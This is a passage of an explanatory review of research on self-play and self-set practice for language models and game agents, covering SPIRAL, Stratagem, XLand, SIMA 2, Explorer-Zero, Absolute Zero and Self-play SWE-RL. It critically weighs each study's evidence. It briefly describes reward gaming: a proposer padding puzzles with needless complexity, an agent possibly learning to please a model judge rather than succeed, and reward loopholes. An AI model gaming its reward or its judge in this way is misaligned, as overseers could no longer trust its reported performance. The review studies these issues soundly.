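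These win rates fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it. A model that learns nothing also wins half its games against a recent copy, and a model that wins 62.5% of its games still has many losses to learn from. The Go adversary illustrates the argument better. After training only against frozen versions of KataGo, it could beat a superhuman program but not an amateur.

Self-play also helped with other games. On larger versions of the three games, such as noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, the model's average win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 11.0% to 36.1%. Imitation raised it to only 18.4%. Results on new games are harder to interpret. In the dice game Pig, the base model won 0.2% of its games, while a version that had practised only noughts and crosses won 97.6%, the same as an ordinary instruction-following model. Practising noughts and crosses is unlikely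 to teach a model to gamble with dice, so the base model had probably failed at something basic, such as giving its moves in the required form.

### Which habits carried over

Liu, Yu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1, to look for recurring kinds of reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. They focused on three:

| Kind of reasoning | Share of poker games, late in training | Share of mathematics answers, late in training |
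|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising patterns | 35% | 45% |

An expected value is the average result of a choice, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet always loses two chips by matching it but only one by folding. Few mathematics problems involve such choices, which would explain why the habit is rarer there.

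Liu, Yu and colleagues treat these percentages as rates of transfer, but they only show that the same habits appear in both poker and mathematics. Mathematics problems often call for work by cases, and a model might do that just as often without having played poker. A more informative test would compare the model's mathematics answers before and after poker with those of a model trained on something else.

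A habit can also carry over without producing a correct answer. In the paper's example of expected values in mathematics, the model averages a sum of products over all arrangements of six numbers. It replaces the average of each product with the product of the averages, which is valid for independent numbers. These numbers are not independent, because each fills only one place in an arrangement, so the final answer is wrong.

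### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the win

A reward for winning reinforces whatever the model wrote in the games it won. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that this includes rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen", which are useless outside poker. Their method also has GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of the games:

new advantage = game advantage × transferability + 0.2 × development

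Transferability runs from 0 to 1 and is high for reasoning that would still make sense without the game's vocabulary. Development runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. If a model relied on poker lore alone, its transferability would be 0, and it would learn nothing from the win or loss itself. The first part of the formula therefore rewards abstract reasoning only when the model wins, and gives the full penalty to a model that reasons abstractly and loses.

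Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with Stratagem on the same three games and reran SPIRAL. On the eight tests that both papers used, the model averaged 33.1 before training, 37.5 after SPIRAL and 43.3 after Stratagem, by their figures. SPIRAL therefore added 4.4 points in their rerun, compared with 10.5 in the original, and Stratagem's score is slightly below what Liu, Yu and colleagues reported for plain self-play. Shorter training may be one reason. Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) per run, compared with about 200 on newer chips for the original.

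Some of the improvements also rest on very few problems. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, Stratagem's score rose from 10% to 20%, or from three correct answers to six.

Human judges who did not know which model had written what rated the abstraction of the reasoning at 2.48 out of 5 for the untrained model, 3.24 after SPIRAL and 4.06 after Stratagem. Plain self-play therefore seems to encourage some general reasoning, and selecting for it seems to encourage more. But Stratagem uses scores from GPT-4, a stronger model, so its advantage over SPIRAL does not come from self-play alone.

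### The same practice for different students

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (September 2026) used small networks, rather than a language model, for the self-play. These networks combine learning with search, much as KataGo does, and played four board games against themselves, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. The networks recorded their preferred moves, the alternatives and what each would lead to. Software replayed these lines to check them and turned them into written explanations.

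A student language model then wrote its own answers to the same positions. A frozen copy of the student could also read the explanation, and training moved the student's choice of words towards the copy's. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the procedure with moves and short justifications from a bot that followed simple fixed rules. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

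| Student | Before | After the rule bot's games | After the self-play explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the rule bot accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics, so most of that benefit did not depend on expert play or self-play. The self-play explanations made more of a difference in games the student had never seen, where its win rate rose from 15% before training to 45%, compared with 35% after the rule bot's games. Llama's win rate in these games rose from 45% to 50% with either kind of material, but its mathematics did not improve, so gains in games do not always carry over to mathematics.

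Variety helped more in the study by Molfetta and colleagues than in SPIRAL. When they added versions of the games with altered rules, without increasing the amount of training, the average mathematics score rose from 36.6 to 39.2. This fits the condition that practice should vary in everything except the structure it is meant to teach.

The three papers also report different starting scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 math problems, the untrained model scored 73.4 in SPIRAL, 65.8 in Stratagem and 56.4 in Self-Play Search Distillation. After training with each paper's main method, it scored 78.2, 76.0 and 74.0 respectively. The starting scores span 17 points, but the final scores span only about 4. Part of the larger gains is therefore probably elicitation, meaning that training made up for prompts or grading that suited the untrained model badly.

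### Holes inside the game and gains outside it

The Go and mathematics results come from very different tests. An adversary looks for the kind of position that a Go program handles worst and steers every game towards it. A mistake that matters in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand can then decide almost every game against the adversary. The mathematics tests report an average score on fixed questions, which were not chosen to expose a particular model's weaknesses. In Scientific American, Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

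The two tests also depend on different things that practice can teach. To judge large rings correctly, KataGo needed experience with them, but they hardly ever appeared in games between two copies of the same network. A language model may get better at mathematics through habits that it uses in every game, such as listing its options, working out where each one leads and finishing with a clear answer. These habits are shared elements in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense, and even a three-card game can strengthen them through constant practice, while rare positions remain unexplored. This would also help explain why the gains depend so much on which model is trained, because a model that already has these habits, or cannot apply them to mathematics, would gain little.

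SPIRAL's model may have exploitable weaknesses too. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested it against existing models and other versions of itself, but not against an opponent trained to beat it. Kuhn poker would be a good game for such a test, because it is small enough to calculate exactly how much the best possible opponent could win against the model.

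## Agents that set their own tasks in simulated worlds

People chose the games that KataGo and SPIRAL's model practised. In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a training system that picked games for its agents from an enormous supply. By late 2025 DeepMind was using a language model to invent tasks for an agent inside commercial video games.

### Choosing among billions of games

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds with platforms, ramps and coloured objects. An agent sees the world in first person and receives a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. Goals combine a few relations (near, on, seeing, holding) and their opposites. Other players have their own goals, so these few relations can produce hide and seek, capture the flag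 and a vast number of unnamed games. A game lasts 900 time steps, and the agent earns a point for each step at which its goal is met.

Most randomly generated games are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the system tried out each one first. The agent played it ten times, and so did a control player that acted at random. The game went into training only if it met three conditions:

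1. The agent rarely scored high, so there was something left to learn.
2. The agent almost always beat the random player by a set margin, so the game was not hopeless.
3. The random player scored low, so points required some skill.

The thresholds also changed. Several agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds, and altered copies of the better agents replaced the worse ones. Performance on a separate set of validation games determined which agents were better, so results from outside the practice games shaped the curriculum. When Stooke and colleagues removed the filter, the agent's score on its harder games (the 10th percentile) fell by about 65%.

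The final agent scored at least one point in 95% of 11,746 held-out tasks. The rest were impossible for people too, for instance because they required making an opponent pick something up. One point out of 900 is a low threshold, but the agent averaged 585 points on 42 games that people wrote.

Two years later, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added hidden rules to XLand. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. Their agent, AdA, had to discover such rules by experiment. It got several trials at each task and could remember earlier ones, but its network did not change between trials. With more trials, it improved on over 80% of the held-out tasks. On 30 handwritten tasks, its scores rose about as steeply as those of human players, though the players complained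 of lag.

Bauer and colleagues compared random selection with two ways of choosing practice tasks: a difficulty filter like XLand's, and a method that favours tasks with high estimated regret, the difference between the score the agent could get and the score it does get. Both clearly beat random selection. Agents that drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks also did better on new tasks than agents limited to 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network. Bauer and colleagues suspect that large networks overfit the smaller pool, which came from combining only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games.

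### A language model as task-setter

In XLand, people designed the language for expressing goals, and a program could check exactly whether a goal was met. Commercial video games rarely have such a language or such a check. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) at Google DeepMind used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to set goals and judge whether they were met.

The agent, SIMA 2, is a small Gemini model that watches the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly by imitating human players and then by reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that people suggested. It trained on seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research environments. The team held out the Viking survival game ASKA, Minecraft, the story game The Gunk, and photorealistic scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates worlds an agent can move through.

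Self-set practice in a new world then runs as follows:

1. One Gemini model looks at the current situation and gives the agent an instruction that seems achievable.
2. The agent attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, for completing the task and for not doing anything unnecessary. A score of 50 counts as success.
4. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the task-setter can give it more practice at whatever it does badly.

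In ASKA, the SIMA Team first tested only the scoring and training, using a fixed list of tasks supplied by people. At first, the agent succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. For example, it learned to put out a campfire and find a rain collector. The agent had practised these same tasks, so its improvement shows learning rather than transfer.

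Next, Gemini also set the tasks, after being prompted to focus on skills needed to progress in the game. A person then guided the trained agent through ASKA with instructions. Within an hour, it built a shelter and got much further than the original SIMA 2. This is better evidence because the game's own milestones, rather than Gemini's scores, measured progress.

The Genie 3 experiment comes closest to a test of transfer. The agent practised tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The team tested it on new tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the practised tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the new ones.

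Before practising in the new world, the agent had already learned from human demonstrations in other games, and these contributed much of its skill. Without gameplay training, the small Gemini model succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the ten training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. The paper's claim that SIMA 2 learns new skills "from scratch" is therefore true only in the sense that the agent was new to that world. The SIMA Team did not compare self-set practice with an equal investment in human demonstrations of ASKA, or with practice on randomly chosen instructions. The experiments therefore show that practising in a new game helps, but they don't establish that Gemini is good at choosing what to practise.

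SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks, precise control and complicated scenes, and it remembers only its recent past. Gameplay training also lowered its scores relative to the original Gemini model, by about 8% on a coding test, 15% in mathematics and 20% on science questions. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest. It doesn't report these scores for the agents that went on to practise alone, or how those agents performed in the other games, so it is unclear whether practice in ASKA made the agent worse at Valheim.

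### When the judge is also a model

A learned judge lets agents practise almost anything that shows on a screen, but its mistakes become part of the reward. If an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the judge passes every success but also one failure in ten, then 1,000 attempts produce 50 rewarded successes and 95 rewarded failures. About two thirds of the rewarded attempts are therefore failures. The problem is worst for new skills, where successes are rare. Training can also make it worse by favouring the failures that look most like successes.

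For SIMA 2, the SIMA Team adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores matched human preferences on a small set of attempts. The same judge then supplied both the reward and the reported scores in ASKA's fixed tasks and in Genie 3. An agent that outscores experienced players might be better at these tasks, or it might have learned habits that raise the judge's scores, such as walking straight to the target where a person would look around first. The team already had automatic checks for other ASKA tasks, which read text on the game's screen, and had used them to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor. Similar checks, or human raters, could have distinguished between these two explanations.

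Agents that operate desktop programs face the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) warns that using a judge's verdicts directly as rewards can bias training and make it unstable, and proposes modelling the judge's errors and correcting for them. This should help as long as the error rates hold steady, but the estimates will become inaccurate if the agent drifts towards attempts that are harder to judge.

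### Exploring before proposing

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) avoids a learned judge by having the proposer carry out its own task first. The proposer explores the environment, declares a task and tries to complete it, saving a snapshot of the environment when it finishes. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the task description. A program then compares the solver's changes with those in the snapshot. The proposer has therefore shown that every accepted task is possible.

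On the way, the proposer can also mark subtasks and save a snapshot for each. In one household task, it took a plate, cooled it in the fridge, marked "Cool a plate" as a subtask and put the plate back in the cabinet. The rewards are:

proposer's reward = 1 − |2p − 1| + 0.3 × number of subtasks + 0.3 × number of kinds of action used

solver's reward = 1 if the final state matches, otherwise the share of subtasks completed

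Here p is again the solve rate. An invalid proposal receives no reward. The first part of the proposer's reward is again higher for tasks of medium difficulty, and is at most 1.

The subtasks matter most when tasks are long and every attempt in a group fails. If an agent solves a task 1% of the time, all the attempts in a group of 16 will fail about 85% of the time, and getting that below 5% would take 299 attempts per task. With four subtasks, a failed attempt that completed two gets a reward of 0.5 and one that completed none gets 0, so training can favour the attempt that got further. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Spotify and Amazon, about 22% of attempts got no reward by the end of training with subtasks, compared with 39% without.

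The bonuses could lead the proposer to pad its tasks, since two subtasks and three kinds of action already earn 1.5, more than ideal difficulty does. Liu, Belli and colleagues checked for this and found that the proposer with subtasks made fewer app calls than one without, and more of its calls contributed to the final task. The formula still has another loophole, because a solver that cools the plate and then stops has completed every marked subtask and earns the same full reward as one that also puts the plate away.

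The table shows success rates on held-out tasks in AppWorld and two text-based environments: ALFWorld, a household, and ScienceWorld, which has simple science experiments.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted to these environments | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
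| Reinforcement learning on people's tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then people's tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

These are Qwen models with 4 billion parameters, or 30 billion in AppWorld. Training on tasks written by people still worked better than training on tasks the models wrote themselves, but only by three points in AppWorld. AppWorld's creators had spent five months producing its data. Combining the two kinds of tasks worked well, although the combined runs presumably had more training in total.

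Much of the benefit comes from exploration. Without it, the proposer wrote tasks in one go from a description of ScienceWorld, and the solver's most common final state served as the right answer. The model's score fell from 7.0% before training to 4.8% after. Letting the proposer act in the environment raised the trained model's score to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%. Adding subtasks changed both the tasks and the rewards, so the experiment cannot show which change helped more.

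### New tasks, new worlds and new skills

Explorer-Zero's results show generalisation only to new tasks in a familiar environment. Each agent practised and was tested with the same commands and the same kinds of object. Although no one wrote the training tasks, people who knew the environments gave the proposer hints about what to practise. The ScienceWorld prompt instructed the proposer to begin each task with an instruction to focus on the main object, and the AppWorld prompt described tasks that span two apps as the most valuable.

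XLand's test worlds had new layouts but came from a similar generator and kept the same physics. Minecraft and ASKA differed much more from the worlds SIMA 2 had trained in. It could still do some tasks in both games before any self-set practice there, including tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, so much of its ability to cope with new worlds came from its original training. The Genie 3 experiment suggests that self-set practice can add to this ability, at least for finding things.

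There is less evidence of new kinds of skill. In one XLand test without ramps, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against a higher floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up. This may have been partly luck, and the agent failed when it needed several ramps. It also fell into chasms and got stuck, because no training world had contained a place without a way out. AdA failed a task that people could do, in which it had to move one object with another. This almost never came up in training. Like KataGo's large rings, these situations were too rare during training for the agents to learn to handle them.

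Broad practice may still make new skills quicker to learn. Stooke and colleagues gave the XLand agent about 30 minutes of extra training on individual handwritten games. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while an agent with no earlier training reached 9% in the same time. One game required the agent to lead another player to a particular floor, which it had been unable to do before the extra training.

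### Web pages and desktop programs

Explorer-Zero's method needs an environment that a program can reset and inspect, which rules out the live web. Computer-use agents operate ordinary software through its screen or built-in tools, and researchers working on them often generate practice environments along with the tasks. *EE-MCP* (2026) does this for a code editor, a spreadsheet program and the Chrome browser. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger version in which agents produce the tasks, environments and verifiers, while people supervise and step in where necessary.

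*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that models cannot invent good desktop tasks from memory because their original training data contains little experience of specific programs. Explorer-Zero's failure with one-shot tasks in ScienceWorld fits this argument. The paper also criticises SEAgent, an earlier self-training system, for producing agents that specialise in one environment when real users keep changing software.

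Self-set tasks can also improve the software around a model instead of the model itself. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), a system called Agent S4 repeatedly rewrites the interface an agent uses to view and control a computer, and tests each version on synthetic tasks. The resulting interfaces outperformed human-designed ones, although the system had seen no benchmark tasks while building them. They also worked with other models, so the improvements were not specific to the model used during practice.

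## Absolute Zero: writing code puzzles and getting better at mathematics

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues described in May 2025, needs only a Python interpreter, not a game or simulated world. Its model practised on code puzzles it wrote itself and then did much better on competition mathematics. The optimistic case for self-set practice relies heavily on this result, so it matters how large the gain is and how much of it comes from the model choosing its own puzzles.

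### One program, three puzzles

Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. The model has to work out whichever part is missing. One program in the paper takes a list of numbers and a target, and returns every pair in the list whose product equals the target. Zhao and colleagues show it as an output puzzle, but the same program can serve in all three forms:

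| Form | What the model sees | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program, the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and the target 10 | The output, which is the pair (2, 5) |
| Abduction | The program and the output (2, 5) | Any input that produces it, such as the list 2, 5 and the target 10 |
| Induction | Several inputs with their outputs, and a short hint in words | A program that behaves the same way |

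In an induction puzzle the model sees only half of the input-output pairs, and its program must also get the other half right. Otherwise it could pass with a program that just lists the answers it was shown.

Training follows the usual proposer-solver loop, with one model in both roles. The proposer is given six of its earlier puzzles and writes a different program with an input. For induction puzzles, it instead takes an existing program and writes ten inputs and the hint. The system then runs each new program twice in Python and discards any that crash, use forbidden modules or return different outputs. It estimates a puzzle's solve rate from eight attempts by the solver.

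People supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. The untrained model then wrote the first 256 puzzles. Each training step calls for 192 new ones, 64 of each form.

However, people wrote the proposer's prompt. They described the puzzle as an IQ test, asked for long chains of reasoning and suggested ingredients such as trees, graphs and recursion. The model therefore had a good deal of human guidance about what makes a puzzle worthwhile.

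Where group relative policy optimization compares attempts at the same task, Absolute Zero compares each response with others of the same role and puzzle form:

advantage = (reward − average for this role and form) / standard deviation for this role and form

Absolute Zero uses six averages, one for each combination of its two roles and three forms. SPIRAL's separate baselines for its two players serve a similar purpose. In Absolute Zero, a failed attempt at an impossible puzzle still counts as below average, so impossible puzzles add noise to training instead of having no effect.

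### What the proposer earns

For a valid puzzle, the proposer's reward depends only on the solve rate. It is 0 if the solve rate is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 minus the solve rate. With eight attempts:

| Successes | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The reward is highest, at 0.875, for a puzzle that the solver gets right only once, and drops to zero if the solver never gets it right. Zhao and colleagues, however, write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most.

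Chance softens this. Suppose the solver has a probability s of solving a certain puzzle. Over many sets of eight attempts, the proposer's average reward for it would be:

average reward = (1 − s) − (1 − s)^8

The second term is the probability that all eight attempts fail. The average reward is 0.29 for a puzzle that the solver gets right 5% of the time and 0.50 for one it gets right half the time. It peaks at 0.65 when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time, so a proposer that maximized this reward would choose puzzles of that difficulty. Such puzzles are harder than the ones solved half the time, which maximize the generic p(1 − p) reward, but they can still reasonably be called "moderate".

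The exact solve rate that the reward favors may not matter much. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) reran Absolute Zero with a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half, and the final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They also collected 800 deduction puzzles from different stages of training and gave them to the model before and after its training. The later puzzles were harder, so the proposer does increase the difficulty as training goes on.

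Some of the added difficulty is probably padding. When the solver wrote programs to reproduce the behaviour of the proposer's, its versions were slightly simpler on average. Zhao and colleagues infer that the proposer often makes code look more convoluted than it needs to be. In another trial, they asked the proposer to build new programs out of old ones so that difficulty would accumulate, but it often wrote a program that returned the old program's result unchanged.

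### From code to mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained six models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems and three sets of programming problems. The coder models are versions of Qwen with extra training on code. The overall gain is the average of the mathematics and programming gains.

| Starting model | Mathematics, before and after | Code, before and after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
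| Qwen 7B base | 27.5 → 38.4 | 52.0 → 55.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 14B base | 28.7 → 41.9 | 55.5 → 58.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3B coder | 18.8 → 26.5 | 51.2 → 54.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 7B coder | 23.9 → 39.1 | 56.6 → 61.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 14B coder | 20.2 → 43.0 | 60.0 → 63.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 8B | 3.4 → 6.8 | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.2 |

After training on puzzles they wrote themselves, the two 7B Qwen models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues compare them with six models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on code tasks chosen by people, which gained only 0.65 points on average. If the comparison is fair, training on self-written puzzles transfers to mathematics far better than training on tasks chosen by people.

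The comparison is not quite fair, because the models started from different places. Four of the six comparison models began as Qwen's own instruction-tuned model or a close variant of it. That model already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so it had much less left to gain. Absolute Zero's base model started at 27.5 and finished at 38.4, only slightly above where these four began. Catching up is still impressive, since Qwen's developers had used about a million worked examples and 150,000 reinforcement learning tasks. But gains from such different starting points are weak evidence of which practice is better. The obvious test would be to apply Absolute Zero to the instruction-tuned model, but Zhao and colleagues do not report that result.

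The other two comparison models started from the same 7B coder model as Absolute Zero. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points in mathematics, finishing at 27.5 and 28.5, while Absolute Zero gained roughly 15 points and finished at 39.1. The ratio between gains in this like-for-like comparison is much smaller than the published one, but the gap is still large.

A low starting point cannot be the whole explanation. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on the human-chosen code tasks used for two of the comparison models made performance in mathematics worse, more so for a base model than for an instruction-tuned one. It also found that training on logic puzzles about truthful knights and lying knaves helped with mathematics and hurt coding. Researchers supplied those puzzles, so transfer to mathematics does not require the model to write its own.

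The kind of exercise may matter more than who wrote it. The answer to a deduction puzzle is a value rather than a program, as it would be in an ordinary programming task, and the model has to reach it by working through the steps in words, much as it would in a mathematics problem. Abduction puzzles call for trial and error. In one example, the program looks for consecutive entries in a list that add up to a given sum. The model tries several lists before settling on 2, −1, 1, which works although it differs from the proposer's list. Answers to abduction puzzles also lengthened the most during training. Step-by-step working and trial and error would be shared elements in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense, though nobody has tested directly whether they explain the gains.

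Two of the comparison models started from the same 7B base model but trained on mathematics problems. One used 8,500 problems and scored 38.5, almost exactly the same as Absolute Zero. The other used 57,000 and scored 41.6. Training on code puzzles that the model wrote for itself therefore improved its mathematics about as much as training on the smaller set of human problems, and somewhat less than training on the larger set.

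In the paper's headline result, the 7B coder version of Absolute Zero scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best earlier model, which was trained on 57,000 problems. But this ranking depended on the starting model. When Absolute Zero started from the same base model as the earlier model, it scored 46.8, which is 1.8 points below the earlier model's 48.6.

The mathematics averages also depend heavily on a small number of problems. Half of each average comes from three competition sets with 100 problems in total, and the models had one try at each problem. For the 7B coder model, 13 more correct answers on these sets account for about 6 points of the 15.2-point gain in its average.

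An independent rerun found a smaller effect. *CompassPlay* trained the same 7B coder model with Absolute Zero's reward three times, using different random seeds. On MATH500, the model's score rose from 53.4 to 60.7, compared with a rise from 54.0 to 72.6 in the original paper. On a set of 40 competition problems, its score fell from 45.0 to 43.9, whereas the original paper reported a rise from 40.0 to 57.5. The rerun lasted 200 steps, while the original settings list 500, and it averaged scores over the last 50 steps. The average across its five mathematics sets still rose from 40.5 to 47.7. The transfer is real, but 7 points may be a safer estimate than 15 for a run of this length.

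### Bigger models, and Llama

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more, because the coder models gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, from smallest to largest. Nearly all of this trend comes from mathematics. In code, the 14B coder model gained slightly less than the 3B one.

The trend also depends on an odd starting score. Before training, the 14B coder model did worse in mathematics than the 7B one. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 14B model scored 10.7, while the 3B coder model scored 18.4. A model almost five times the size is unlikely to be less capable, so the low score probably reflects how it answered. Part of its 22.8-point gain would then be elicitation. The base models started from more plausible scores, and doubling their size raised the overall gain only from 7.0 to 8.0 points. Larger models may well benefit more, but the coder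 results exaggerate the difference.

Llama gained only 3.2 points overall from Absolute Zero. Its mathematics score rose 3.4 points to 6.8, and one extra correct answer on the 2024 AIME accounts for more than half a point of that gain. A version of Llama trained on mathematics problems that people chose did little better, scoring 7.2. The weak result therefore seems to have more to do with Llama than with self-written practice, as it did when Llama practised games.

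### How much the choice of puzzles contributes

To find out which parts of the system matter, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the 7B base model.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 52.0 | 39.8 |
| Full system | 38.4 | 55.2 | 46.8 |
| Only the solver trained | 36.0 | 54.8 | 45.4 |
| No past puzzles in the proposer's prompt | 33.1 | 54.4 | 43.8 |
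| No induction puzzles | 33.3 | 54.2 | 43.8 |
| Deduction puzzles only | 32.0 | 54.6 | 43.3 |

Training the proposer accounts for 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained overall, or about a fifth. Without it, the model still writes its own puzzles, and training the solver can still change them because the proposer and solver share one network. But the model is no longer rewarded for writing puzzles of a useful difficulty.

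Variety mattered more. Removing past puzzles from the prompt lowered the score by 3.0 points, probably because the proposer was then less likely to write something new. Using only one puzzle form lowered it by 3.5. This again supports varied practice, though the variety came largely from the designers, who chose the three forms and told the model to write puzzles unlike its earlier ones. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be partly luck.

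The independent rerun in *CompassPlay* showed even less benefit from the proposer's reward. With only the solver trained, the model scored 48.0 in mathematics, compared with 47.7 for the full system. In coding, the full system scored higher, at 56.9 to 55.0. The solver-only scores come from a single run, but they give no sign that learning to choose puzzles helped with mathematics.

Other evidence suggests that the proposer matters more. Chae and colleagues call it the critical component because it supplies varied and increasingly difficult questions. However, they did not show that leaving it untrained lowers scores, and their change to its reward made little difference. *SPICE* (2025), which draws its questions from documents, found that the solver improved more slowly when the proposer was not trained. Perhaps training a proposer helps more when it can draw on a large collection of outside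 material.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to improve the curriculum. They rewarded the proposer for more complex programs and, separately, for programs unlike those in its prompt, but neither reward made a significant difference to performance. In another trial, they replaced the model's initial puzzles with programs from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. Coding scores rose sooner but plateaued at about the same level, and mathematics scores ended up lower. This is some evidence for self-written material, though the paper gives no figures for the comparison.

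A few problems from outside the system can help the proposer choose puzzles. *CompassPlay* used 32 human-written mathematics problems to judge which puzzles were useful, without training the solver on them. The solver scored 50.4 in mathematics and 58.4 in coding, compared with 47.7 and 56.9 under Absolute Zero's reward. But its mathematics scores varied by almost 3 points between runs, and the method takes more computing, so its lead in mathematics shrinks to 0.7 points when computing time is equal.

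*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) guides the proposer more openly. They object that Absolute Zero has no goal beyond difficulty, and that many hard puzzles teach nothing useful. They give the proposer one of 146 programming problems that the 7B coder model had failed 100 times in a row, even after ordinary reinforcement learning. It writes an easier version, then a harder version of that one without access to the original. On later problems from the same benchmark, the share solved within 20 attempts was 2.5% higher than with Absolute Zero. Some of the 146 problems also became solvable. This guided practice did about as well overall as ordinary reinforcement learning on 601 human-written problems.

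In the original paper, Zhao and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on the same number of deduction, abduction and induction puzzles from another source, such as people or a different model. Their ablations can therefore show that rewarding the proposer adds little, but not how much the model gains from writing the puzzles itself. Because the puzzle forms matter so much, a fixed set of good puzzles in all three forms might have produced much of the same improvement.

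Python's check on new puzzles may be the most essential part of the loop. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop with only output puzzles and varied both the rewards and the filter on new puzzles. The untrained model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly. When the filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to 71%. With that filter, accuracy still reached 67% when the solver's reward depended only on agreement among its own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried, including rewards based on Python's results.

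Bad programs ruin the training even when the marking is accurate, because some of them have no single right answer. Their output may depend on random ordering inside Python or on how Python displays decimals. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language whose programs always return one whole number. There, a solver with accurate marks no longer collapsed without the filter, but it improved little. A solver rewarded for agreeing with itself still collapsed.

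Small leaks in the filter did damage that the tests didn't reveal. When Pu and colleagues let 5% of the rejected programs through while rewarding the solver for agreement, the gap between that reward and the solver's true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. The solver's accuracy on separate output puzzles collapsed only when 40% of the rejected programs got through.

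## Self-play SWE-RL: planting and repairing bugs in real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue against Absolute Zero that a model practising with only a Python interpreter cannot gain knowledge beyond the interpreter's rules and what it already knows. They imagine a person who can only type programs into the interpreter. That person might eventually learn every detail of Python, but not how people build a web server or a plotting library, because the language's rules don't determine that. Real software projects can supply more because they contain years of their programmers' decisions. This is a concrete case of Liu, Qi and colleagues' argument that self-play keeps working only while new information comes in.

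Wei and colleagues, many of them at Meta, released Self-play SWE-RL in December 2025 (SWE stands for software engineering). The system practises on repositories, which hold a project's code, its tests and usually a history of changes. A single model with 32 billion parameters plants bugs in a project as the bug-writer and repairs them as the solver. The model is a version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. People supply the repositories with the necessary libraries installed, but they don't supply bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

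### From repository to exercise

Each exercise goes through these steps:

1. The bug-writer explores the project, finds its tests and works out how to run them. It writes a script that runs a selection of tests and a small program that turns the output into a list of passes and failures.
2. It breaks the code, either by deleting substantial pieces or by undoing past changes, such as old bug fixes.
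3. It deletes or loosens some of the tests that now fail. This hides the bug, much as real bugs survive because no test covers them.
4. Software checks the bug and discards it if it is invalid.
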